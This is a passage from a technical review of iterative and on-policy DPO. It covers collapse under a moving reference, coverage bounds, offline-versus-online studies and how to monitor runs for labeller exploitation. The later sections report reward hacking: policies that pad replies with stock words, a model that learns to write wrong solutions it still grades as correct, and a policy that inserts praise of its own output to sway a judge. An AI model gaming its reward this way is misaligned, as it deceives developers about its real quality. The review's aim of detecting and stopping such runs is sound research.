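If people agree on the order of the responses, their preferences don't form a cycle, but repeated rounds can concentrate probability on one response. The paper proves that, under strong transitivity and with no ties between adjacent responses in the order, copying the policy into the reference after every round eventually moves all the probability to the top response. With α below 1, every response keeps some probability, but those below the top may keep very little.

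The paper identifies λ/(β(1 − α)) as the quantity that drives the collapse, so more on-policy sampling should make it worse. This appears to rest on an algebraic slip. The proof multiplies the difference in win rates by λ, although the sampling mixture has already taken λ into account. Without the extra factor, the log-ratio between neighbouring responses settles at its value under the original reference plus

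(w_μ(better) − w_μ(worse))/(β(1 − α)),

where μ is the sampling mixture in the limit. The on-policy share now matters only through the win rates. The paper's own theorem for DPO has no factor of λ in this place.

In the example with excellent, good and poor responses, IPO with β = 1, a uniform reference and uniform sampling gives the excellent response a probability of 0.41 if the reference stays fixed. Raising α to 0.9 increases this to 0.89, and then switching to fully on-policy sampling increases it only to 0.91. Even a fixed dataset leads to collapse if the developer keeps updating the reference, so keeping old data in the mix is no substitute for keeping the reference fixed.

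### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

The paper illustrates these results with ratings from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It uses four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, it picks one of the five attributes at random and applies the sigmoid to the difference in scores to get a win probability. This produces 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and the analysis excludes the rest.

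The researchers then applied the formula for the next policy 3,000 times in each case. These are calculations on four probabilities, not training runs on a language model, and no one labelled new responses between rounds. The cycles also come partly from switching attributes between pairs, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often people's overall preferences are circular.

In the main runs, λ was 0.5 while α and β varied. In the cyclic cases, a larger α or a smaller β produced stronger oscillations on average, though their strength differed widely between cases. In the transitive cases, the same changes pushed the final entropy close to zero. These patterns held when each win probability was estimated from only five simulated comparisons, but runs from the same case could then collapse at different times or oscillate differently.

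Additional runs varied λ separately. For both IPO and DPO, a larger λ strengthened the oscillations but slightly raised the final entropy in the transitive cases. The higher entropy contradicts the paper's claim that on-policy sampling drives collapse, and it fits the corrected formula better. This may be because many of the ratings are tied. Two responses that draw with each other may differ only in how often they beat a weaker one, and a concentrated policy seldom samples the weaker one.

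For DPO, α had little effect on the size of the oscillations, which depended mainly on β and λ. The simulations suggest that diluting on-policy samples helps against cycles, while a fixed reference and a larger β protect more reliably against collapse.

### Putting original data back into training

Old responses preserve variety better if the model imitates them than if it only compares them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a related loop without DPO, in which the model writes K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model imitates the chosen responses. A fraction 1 − η of the training data can come from a fixed reference distribution. Seeing the model's outputs also shifts users' preferences towards them.

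Without reference data, the loop has an equilibrium for each response, in which the model always writes that response and the users have come to prefer it. If the responses differ in the features users care about, a large enough initial advantage locks one of them in, and a larger K makes this happen faster. The response that comes to dominate may therefore not be the one the original users would have chosen.

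Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, a unique equilibrium exists and the loop reaches it from any starting point. The guarantee is very conservative. If the parameter for the sharpness of users' choices is 1, their bound on how much one round can magnify differences requires at least 99% reference data, even without allowing for changing preferences.

Much less is enough in the A, B, C example with fixed preferences and two candidates per choice. Imitating only the winners lowers C's probability from 0.33 to 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04 over three rounds. If half the training data come from the uniform reference, C settles at 0.22. It cannot fall below one sixth, because C makes up a third of the reference half. Including the same reference responses in a DPO dataset would not guarantee a minimum, since C would appear there mostly as the rejected response.

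Ren and Sutherland measured a rise in the probability of language models' most likely next tokens. This is direct evidence of concentration, but it does not show how many different answers a model would write, and neither do win rates. In the A, B, C example, a policy that always writes A has the same win rate against any opponent as one that writes A and B equally often.

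## When fresh samples beat a fixed dataset

With unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons that cover every response, offline and on-policy DPO reach the same policy, so sampling during training would only waste computation. Real datasets are finite, so fresh samples can help by using labels for comparisons that still affect the outcome. How much they help depends heavily on the starting model, and some models do better with responses that other models wrote.

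### Coverage and the next batch

Coverage measures how well the sampling distribution reaches the responses that the target policy π⋆ is likely to produce. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines it for policies of the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(θ·φ(y)), where φ(y) is a list of numerical features of the response and θ holds the parameters. The coverage constant C is the smallest number such that, for every weighted sum of the features, the variance among responses from π⋆ is at most C times the variance among responses from the sampler. If the sampler is π⋆ itself, C is 1. A large C means that some combination of features varies much more among the target policy's responses than in the data, so the labels carry little information about it.

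Suppose a prompt has one good response and one ordinary response. The reference policy generates the good one 1% of the time, and with β = 0.1 the optimal policy generates it 50% of the time. The good response then wins 61% of comparisons between the two, and C is about 25. Only 2% of the pairs sampled from the reference contain both responses, so a batch of 10,000 pairs yields about 200 useful comparisons. With these, the log-odds of the good response can be estimated with a standard error of about 1.5, so a typical policy after the first round generates it between 19% and 81% of the time.

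A second batch of 10,000 pairs sampled from such a policy contains at least 3,000 useful comparisons and reduces the standard error to 0.37 or less. Another 10,000 pairs from the reference policy would reduce it only to 1.03. An offline learner would need about 155,000 pairs in total to reach 0.37.

Kim and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If r is the distance between the current parameters and the optimal ones, a round with n pairs gives

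(new distance)² ≤ constant × C(r)/n,

where C(r) is the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance r of π⋆. As long as n is large enough for the distance to shrink, C(r) shrinks too, and the next batch of the same size gives a more accurate policy. Below that threshold the loop has nothing to build on. In the example, a batch of 100 pairs would contain two useful comparisons on average.

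### How large the saving is

To get within a distance ε of the optimal parameters, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² pairs in the worst case, where C is the coverage constant of the policy that generated the data. In on-policy DPO, coverage accounts for only about C ln(1/ε) pairs. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and ln(1/ε) is 4.6, which looks like a reduction by a factor of more than 2,000.

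The actual saving is smaller because the on-policy bound has another term, R²/ε², where R limits how far the optimal parameters can be from the reference. This term does not depend on coverage. In the worst case that Kim and colleagues construct, C is about e^R. With R = 5 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the offline learner needs about 1.5 million pairs and the on-policy learner 250,000, a sixfold saving. With R = 10, the numbers are 220 million and 1 million. On-policy sampling therefore saves most when the starting policy is far from the target. The two-response example shows why the extra term is unavoidable. Once the policy produces each response half the time, half of all pairs are useful, and the error falls only as one over the square root of the number of pairs.

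The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a labeller that follows them exactly, an optimal policy within the linear class, bounded rewards, a fixed reference policy and a round of training that finds the exact minimum of the loss. The result explains why the error can fall quickly over a few rounds, but its constants are too large for a developer to use it to work out how many pairs to buy. If β times R is 1, the bound contains a factor of about 2,800 before it accounts for the number of features.

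Kim and colleagues show that, if coverage improves fast enough near the target, a developer can divide its samples into a large first batch, progressively smaller batches, and a large final one. The first batch makes up for poor coverage, and the last provides precision.

### A sampler that needs only two rounds

Kim and colleagues also give a sampler whose data requirement does not depend on C. Half of its data come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which the developer computes before training to make the features vary as evenly as possible. In the two-response example, this distribution picks each response half the time. If the fixed distribution supplies 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs, about 2,500 of those compare the two responses, so the first round is informative. The second round samples from a policy with good coverage, and two rounds are enough.

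The construction extends G-optimal experimental design from statistics and chooses the prompts as well as the responses. It requires a feature vector for every possible response and a separate optimisation for each prompt. Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so a practical version would have to choose from a pool of candidates. Kim and colleagues' main experiments don't include this sampler.

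Those experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO. Averaged over five runs, a small Pythia model summarising Reddit posts kept improving through five rounds of training on fresh pairs, while offline DPO levelled off after one pass through the first round's pairs and then got slightly worse. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%, while three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. The two final models performed about equally on six benchmarks of general ability.

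In the summary experiment, the on-policy runs received new labels in each of the five rounds, while the offline runs reused one round's labels five times. Both had the same amount of training, but the on-policy runs used more labels, so the comparison does not test the theorem's result that fewer labelled pairs are enough. It does show that extra labels keep helping when the pairs are fresh.

### The studies of 2024

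The summary experiment partly replicated a 2024 study in which Guo and colleagues compared online AI feedback with offline preference training and RLHF. Human raters in that study judged the online method best in several tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the language-model judge rather than the fresh responses.

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh responses help, even though a reward model trained on the old data labels them. They used small problems with known rewards, synthetic language tasks, and full-scale training on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. They separated on-policy sampling from what they call a negative gradient, which explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. DPO has this gradient, while supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses lacks it.

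Both features helped, and combining them helped further, especially when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When the best responses were already likely, supervised training on a fixed dataset could do just as well. The A, B, C example shows both effects. Imitating the winners of a fixed, uniformly sampled dataset leaves C at 0.19. DPO on the same pairs lowers it to 0.10, and a second round of imitation, using fresh winners, lowers it to 0.09.

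Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the most careful of these comparisons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for people and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online runs first trained a second preference model, the same size as the policy, on those pairs, then used it to label the policy's fresh responses. Both methods therefore received the same information from the 11-billion-parameter model.

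Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve and to exploit errors in its labels. Online training generally gave higher win rates at the same divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The offline results included several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online method used one setting throughout. They then tested five possible explanations for the difference.

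| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data cover more responses | Train offline on the online run's pairs in random order | Little improvement, except on chat data |
| The fixed dataset contains poor responses | Use pairs from the final online policy instead | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The online method uses a better classifier | Compare each policy's accuracy at picking winners with its win rate | Little positive correlation |
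| The contrastive loss causes the gap | Fine-tune on the winners alone | The gap remains on two of three tasks |
| The policy is too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

The result of the test with shuffled pairs is hard to explain by coverage alone. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling them keeps every useful comparison in the dataset, and under Kim and colleagues' assumptions a learner that minimised its loss on all of them should do well, but Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs mostly did not do well.

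Part of the difference may come from IPO, whose optimal policy depends on the opponents. With shuffled data, the opponents are a mixture of every policy from the run rather than the current policy. The contrastive loss also works poorly on unfamiliar text. The dataset's preferred responses lost probability in every run (the likelihood displacement described earlier), and they lost the most in the offline runs. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the winners, shuffled data gave about the same results as online training. For IPO, larger policies also brought the shuffled runs closer to the online ones on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for today's models than it did for a 770-million-parameter one.

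Tang and colleagues also varied which models generated the fixed data. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better than pairs from two later policies, even though the later policies were much better. The starting policy is therefore a good source if a developer has to generate a dataset once and keep using it. Unlike most public datasets, Tang and colleagues' original datasets were already close to on-policy for the starting policy, because they had fine-tuned it on all the responses.

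### How old the samples can be

Tang and colleagues also found that shuffling the online data slightly did not hurt performance, but shuffling it more did. A sampler can therefore be somewhat out of date. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* measures this directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses from a separate copy of the model, which the trainer updates every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and semi-online when s is larger.

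The table shows accuracy for models trained on maths problems and win rates for models trained on chat prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The standard errors for AMC 2023 are about 5 points.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
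| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On maths, samples up to 100 updates old did as well as fresh ones. Any refreshing closed nearly all of the gap to online training, which a comparison of only the two extremes would not have shown. On chat prompts, training was too unstable to use when the sampler changed only every 100 updates (s = 100). The training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in 32 updates, so it would have seen each prompt about three times before the sampler changed.

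The paper reports similar performance for semi-online and online training on chat as well, but the Arena-Hard results are less clear. The model trained with s = 10 scored 7 points below the fully online one, well outside the stated confidence intervals. With an older GPT-4 judge, the same two models scored within a point of each other. For chat, refreshing every 5 to 10 updates is a reasonable starting point, though a developer should check it against a short run with s = 1.

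How far the policy moves between refreshes matters more than the number of updates, so the safe value of s depends on the learning rate and β. In these maths runs, the preferred responses lost little probability, and adding a supervised term on them did not help. Training on every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference.

Fresh samples improve only the skills that the prompts and labels cover. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts raised it to 57.3%, with a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate than training on chat prompts alone.

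### Models that learn more from other models' responses

All of those results come from one capable chat model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* and found that whether fresh samples beat fixed data depends on the model. Their fixed data were UltraFeedback responses, which come from other models, and the same small reward model labelled the fixed and fresh pairs. They trained each model for two rounds, using either fixed or fresh pairs in each round, and tried all four combinations. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, where "own" means pairs that the model sampled at the start of the round.

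| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

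Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, did better with its own responses than with the fixed data in every comparison. The Zephyr checkpoint had only had supervised fine-tuning. In the first round, it gained more than twice as much from the fixed data as from its own samples, but after it had trained on the fixed data, its own samples became far more useful. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia did better with fixed data throughout, although many of those differences are below two points and could be noise.

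Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what the labeller likes, and later needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, this raised its win rate only to 13.5%, about the same as with its own samples and well below the 20.8% from UltraFeedback. When the first round used UltraFeedback instead, a second round on the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate to 29.3%, which was higher than with more UltraFeedback (23.8%) but lower than with Zephyr's own samples (33.3%). A stronger model's responses are therefore not always the best fixed data.

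This also fits the coverage theory, in which the offline lower bound depends on the coverage of the distribution that generated the responses. A dataset from several good models can cover the target better than a weak policy does. In that case, the fixed data are more informative until the policy's coverage matches the dataset's.

Sun and colleagues base a test that needs little labelling on this finding. For each prompt, the labeller compares each of two policy responses with each of two dataset responses. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the developer should train on fresh pairs, and otherwise on the dataset. The printed formula for the score gives the dataset's share of the wins, but only the policy's share fits the algorithm and the reported values. The policy's share was 0.62 for the original Llama-3, 0.23 for Phi-2, and 0.40 for Zephyr,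 where it rose to 0.66 after training on fixed data.

With DPO, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples, when it had a score of 0.58 but gained more from fixed data. The test failed more badly with the SLiC loss. Llama-3 had a score of 0.66 after a round on fixed data, but training on its own samples then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

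The theory behind the test is weak because it treats two distributions as identical if they rank every pair of responses the same way, even though probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same ranking as 0.6 and 0.4. The test is better understood as a direct check of whether the model already writes better answers than the dataset contains. It is still worth running because it takes few resources. With 500 prompts, the sampling error is at most about 2 percentage points.

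### The case for a stronger teacher

Preference training can look more effective than it is if the starting model learned from a weak teacher. Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined pipelines that used GPT-3.5's responses for supervised fine-tuning and then GPT-4's feedback for reinforcement learning. They found that supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses outperformed the full pipelines, and they attribute virtually all of the reinforcement learning step's gain to the mismatch between the two teachers.

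A developer whose judge is a strong language model should therefore first try fine-tuning on responses written by that judge. On-policy training is worthwhile if it improves on this baseline. The models in this study are old and the gains varied between base models, but the comparison is just as necessary with newer models. It doesn't apply when the judge is a reward model or an answer checker, which can evaluate responses but not write them. It is also of little use to a developer whose model is already about as good as any available teacher.

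### When the policy never writes a good answer

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 10,000 problems, and the trainer samples eight responses to each. Only about 80 problems will get a correct response. A judge can still rank the responses to the rest, but the policy learns only which wrong answer the judge prefers. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, a learner starting from such a policy needs close to as many samples as the coverage constant to learn the best response. Their own on-policy bound also requires that many samples in the first batch.

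The theoretical remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the on-policy objective. Methods such as exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) use one to steer the policy towards responses that could be good but are still uncertain given the labels so far. For example, suppose one style of answer has an average reward of 0.6 over 400 samples and another has 0.5 over 4. If the bonus is one divided by the square root of the sample count, the scores are 0.65 and 1.0, so the policy tries the second style next. A language model rarely writes the same response twice, so counting responses doesn't work, and the uncertainty has to be estimated from the policy or the reward model.

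Kim and colleagues consider many of these objectives too complex to optimise in practice, and note that the objectives don't explain why ordinary on-policy DPO already works well. A bonus also can't make a model solve a problem beyond its ability. When people or a stronger model can supply a few good solutions, fine-tuning on them is safer because it directly raises the chance of success. A bonus is more interesting when no such solutions are available.

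### The cost of sampling

Fresh pairs take more compute than a fixed dataset, and the difference can be roughly estimated by counting operations. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For one pair with responses of equal length, training the policy and running the reference model take 16 units, where a unit is one operation per parameter for each token of one response. Generating the two responses adds 4 units, and scoring them with a reward model of the same size adds 4 more, for a total of 24. Generating and scoring eight responses per prompt, but training on only two, raises the total to 48 units, three times the 16 needed offline.

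The difference in time can be larger because a model generates one token after another, which uses the hardware less efficiently than training does. SAIL's DPR variant took nearly three times as long as DPO, although most of its pairs were not fresh. Semi-online training saves time because generation and training can overlap. If generating a batch takes 30 seconds and an update takes 10 on separate machines, a fully online step takes 40 seconds, while an overlapped one takes little more than 30. Adding machines for generation shortens the overlapped step further. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* makes this argument but reports no measured speed-ups.

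If humans label the fresh samples, five rounds on 10,000 prompts need 50,000 comparisons, whereas a fixed dataset needs 10,000. A preference model trained once on human comparisons avoids the extra labelling. Tang and colleagues used one in their online runs, but it became less accurate as the policy moved away from its training data.

The table combines these results into starting points. "Strong" means the model's responses win more than half of their comparisons with the dataset's, as in Sun and colleagues' test.

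| Starting model | Labeller | Budget | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reward model, judge or answer checker | Enough to generate throughout training | On-policy DPO, refreshing the sampler every 5 to 10 updates |
| Strong | Reward model, judge or answer checker | Small | Two or three large rounds of fresh pairs |
| Strong | People only | Any | One dataset of the model's own responses, then a second round if the first one helps |
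| Weak, but sometimes writes good answers | Reward model, judge or answer checker | Enough for several rounds | One round on varied responses from other models, then repeat the test before switching to fresh pairs |
| Weak, but sometimes writes good answers | People only | Any | A fixed dataset from better models |
| Almost never writes a good answer | Any | Any | Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions, or exploration if there are none |
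| Any | A language model that writes better answers than the policy | Any | Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's responses, as the baseline that on-policy training has to beat |

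## Checking a run for exploitation of the labeller

Fresh samples let a policy learn about responses that were rare at the start, whether those responses are good or the labeller overrates them. When a bad response wins a comparison, the update makes it more likely, so the next batch contains more copies of it, and those copies win again. An on-policy loop therefore produces more undeserved wins every round, while their number in a fixed dataset stays the same.

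### An overrated response takes over

Suppose the A, B, C example has a fourth response, D, which is as bad as C. Its true reward is 0, but the labeller gives it 2 ln 4.5, or about 3.0. D therefore beats A 82% of the time, when it should win only 18% of the time. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.09 and 0.01 for A, B, C and D, and β is 1. Every round runs to completion, and the developer then copies the policy into the reference.

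| Rounds completed | Probability of D | Pairs with D in the next batch | Average reward, according to the labeller | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2% | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 9% | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 33% | 1.77 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 75% | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 97% | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.95 | over 99% | 2.94 | 0.07 |

The true reward rises in the first round because the policy also learns to avoid C. After that, D replaces A and B. The labeller's average rises in every round, so a developer who watches only the training reward would think the run was succeeding.

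With a fixed reference, D's probability would stay at 0.05 for β = 1, but would end above 0.9999 for the more common β = 0.1 if training ran to completion. Unlimited offline data would give the same result, because the fault is in the labels. But 1,000 pairs from the starting policy contain only about 20 with D, so a policy trained on a real offline dataset would learn much less about it. Sampling more responses per prompt makes D's probability rise faster. With eight samples instead of two, D appears for 8% of prompts in the first round, and a labeller that picks the response with the highest reward then labels D the winner.

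### Overoptimised reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured this effect using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller. The labeller compared two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels, then used PPO to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran four such cycles, mostly with eight random seeds.

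In the first cycle, the larger model's score for the policy fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. In later cycles, which used a small reward model retrained on the latest policy's responses, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones. The gains flattened after three cycles, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

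The starting point of each cycle also mattered, and restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous cycle's policy, the average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth cycle. Averaging that policy's weights with those of an earlier starting point helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. These results come from small models with a very weak KL penalty, so other developers cannot reuse 200 as a threshold.

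*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO, using reward models fitted to human preferences. On mental health counselling, the model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On creative writing, its score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The scores from the reward models kept rising. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

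Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 pairs that penalised the habits they had found, and retrained the counselling reward model on these together with its original 30,000. The new policy exploited the new reward model as well, mostly in different ways. This seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues, but the new pairs were labelled differently. The preferred response was one that showed none of the listed habits and had a high score from the old reward model. No one judged the responses afresh, so the retraining corrected only the known faults. Accuracy on the reward model's test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, and neither figure indicated that the policy would exploit the reward model.

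A run can exploit the labeller even when the labeller is right about every pair. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model whose better responses also tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. The judge did not favour the keyword when the content was otherwise similar, but comparisons don't record why a response won. Under both PPO and DPO, the share of responses with the keyword rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Repeatedly retraining the reward model suppressed the keyword only in the fifth cycle, and the win rate then improved more slowly. Once both responses in most pairs contain the keyword, the labels no longer reward it, but they don't penalise it.

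### Length and other styles

Longer responses were the first widely reported symptom of labeller exploitation in iterative DPO. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared training a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback's responses with training it on its own, using the same ranking model to label both. Training on its own responses increased the model's average answer length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 8.8 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.9. Further rounds improved the scores and lengthened the answers again.

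Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss is partly the cause, because a model's own responses are so alike that they are hard to rank. On their similarity measure, the two responses in a pair scored 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 in UltraFeedback. Their remedy subtracts a multiple of β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) from the margin, which increases the weight on pairs where the reference model already gives the winner a higher probability. Responses 2 and 3 in the earlier table have reference log-probabilities of −37 and −52. With β = 0.1 and a multiple of 0.2, the pair's factor rises from 0.55 to 0.62. Since longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, the change also tends to increase the weight on pairs where the winner is shorter. Combined with a supervised term on the preferred response, it gave better scores than DPO at the same length, though length still grew.

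The labeller's preferences matter at least as much as the loss. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the language-model judges it tested preferred longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of text and images favour wordier versions of the same answer and tend to favour their own outputs. The preference for length carries over into training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on labels that simply favoured the larger model's response.

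Preference optimisation can also shorten replies. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used judges that chose the shorter reply in 68% of the pairs they agreed on, and DPO shortened the model's replies. Matching the two responses in each pair to within 30 characters did not prevent the shortening, because the colloquial style that the judges preferred also tends to be brief.

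### Policies that label their own pairs

A policy can also act as the judge, as in self-rewarding training, where the latest model scores its own responses using a grading prompt. Unlike labels drawn from the policy's margins, these grades can add information, because a model may give a high grade to a good answer that it seldom generates. However, each update changes the labeller as well as the policy.

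Shen and colleagues tested this with the same Mistral model. Training on the model's own grades led to a win rate of 14.5% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the 14.4% from UltraFeedback's original pairs. The separate ranking model's labels led to 18.8%. Labels from a larger language model acting as judge led to 13.9%, no better than the policy's own grades.

Exploitation is more likely in long runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved a great deal at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would still grade as correct. Including the true answer in the grading prompt for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. A policy can also exploit a separate judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a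 policy can learn to insert praise of its own output, and bases part of the reward on fixed rules to counter this.

Other evidence suggests that such loops are often harmless. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs and found that the models' traits usually stayed the same or faded. When a trait grew, the text generally degenerated too, and the effect usually disappeared with a different random seed. Continual DPO was a partial exception, because the trait grew while the text stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences kept getting shorter. The trait did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

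### What to log

For monitoring, the developer needs a few hundred labelled pairs from the starting model and a set of held-out prompts. The pairs stay the same so that their log-probabilities are comparable between checks. The current policy generates new answers to the prompts at each check.

The fresh answers give an estimate of the KL divergence. For the four responses in the earlier table, the estimate is (3 − 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2. The average of −log π over the same answers estimates the entropy, but it grows with answer length, so it also helps to count the distinct answers or openings per prompt.

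| Measurement | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, fixed pairs | Preferred rises, rejected falls | The policy is learning the labels |
| The same | Both fall | Probability is moving to responses outside the set, which may be better or worse |
| Margin, fixed pairs | Grows while the second labeller's win rate stays flat | The policy is learning tastes peculiar to the training labeller |
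| KL divergence | Rises quickly with little gain in the second labeller's win rate | The reference pull is too weak, or an exploit is spreading |
| Entropy and distinct responses | Fall steadily | Probability is concentrating, which also happens with an accurate labeller |
| Repeated openings or words | One spreads across unrelated prompts | The labeller probably rewards it, or something that goes with it |
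| Length | Moves steadily in one direction | The labeller favours that length or a related style |
| Share of tied labels | Rises | The responses are too alike to compare, or the labeller's scores have reached their ceiling |
| Win rate under a second labeller | Falls while the training reward rises | The policy is exploiting the training labeller |
| The same | Rises with the training reward | The responses are better, or both labellers share a bias |

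A fall in both log-probabilities (likelihood displacement) is not enough reason to stop a run. Shen and colleagues saw this fall while their benchmark scores improved, using their modified margin before they added the supervised term. Ties can also become more common late in a bad run. In the example with D, 91% of pairs compare D with itself after five rounds.

The second labeller is the most informative entry in the table if its errors differ from the first one's. Two judges that are both biased towards long answers will both give high scores to a run that produces them. Human raters are the safest choice for a small sample, and a judge with a known bias towards short answers is a useful check on one biased towards long answers.

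These measurements must come from the policy's own responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the exploitation to another feature. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The test results are identical in all four, but training turns out differently in each. They recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

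### When to stop

In the example with D, the training labeller gives the policy win rates of 53%, 58% and 68% against the starting model after one, two and three rounds. A second labeller that follows the true rewards gives 51%, 47% and 37%. The right decision is to stop after the second round and return to the policy from the first round.

With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 points and the difference between two of them has one of up to 2.2, so the first drop of almost 4 points could be chance. With 2,000 prompts, the same drop would be about 2.4 standard errors and less likely to be chance. A reasonable rule is to stop when the second labeller's win rate falls two standard errors below its best value, or fails to improve at three checks in a row, and restore the best checkpoint. The developer should measure that checkpoint again on new prompts, because the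 best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

In some published runs, stopping earlier would have kept a better model. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% after two rounds to 23.4% after three. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs, restoring the best checkpoint would have recovered the 0.32 points lost by the end. Restoring a checkpoint does not make the labeller more accurate, so further training from that checkpoint would probably run into the same problem.

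Limits on length and style take less work to check. Three of the speech-style model's five rounds were rejected for breaking limits set before training, without any comparison of response quality. Suitable limits depend on the task. A change of more than 20% in average length, or the same opening in more than a quarter of replies, would be a sensible trigger for reading samples, though no study cited here tests these values.

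### Repairs

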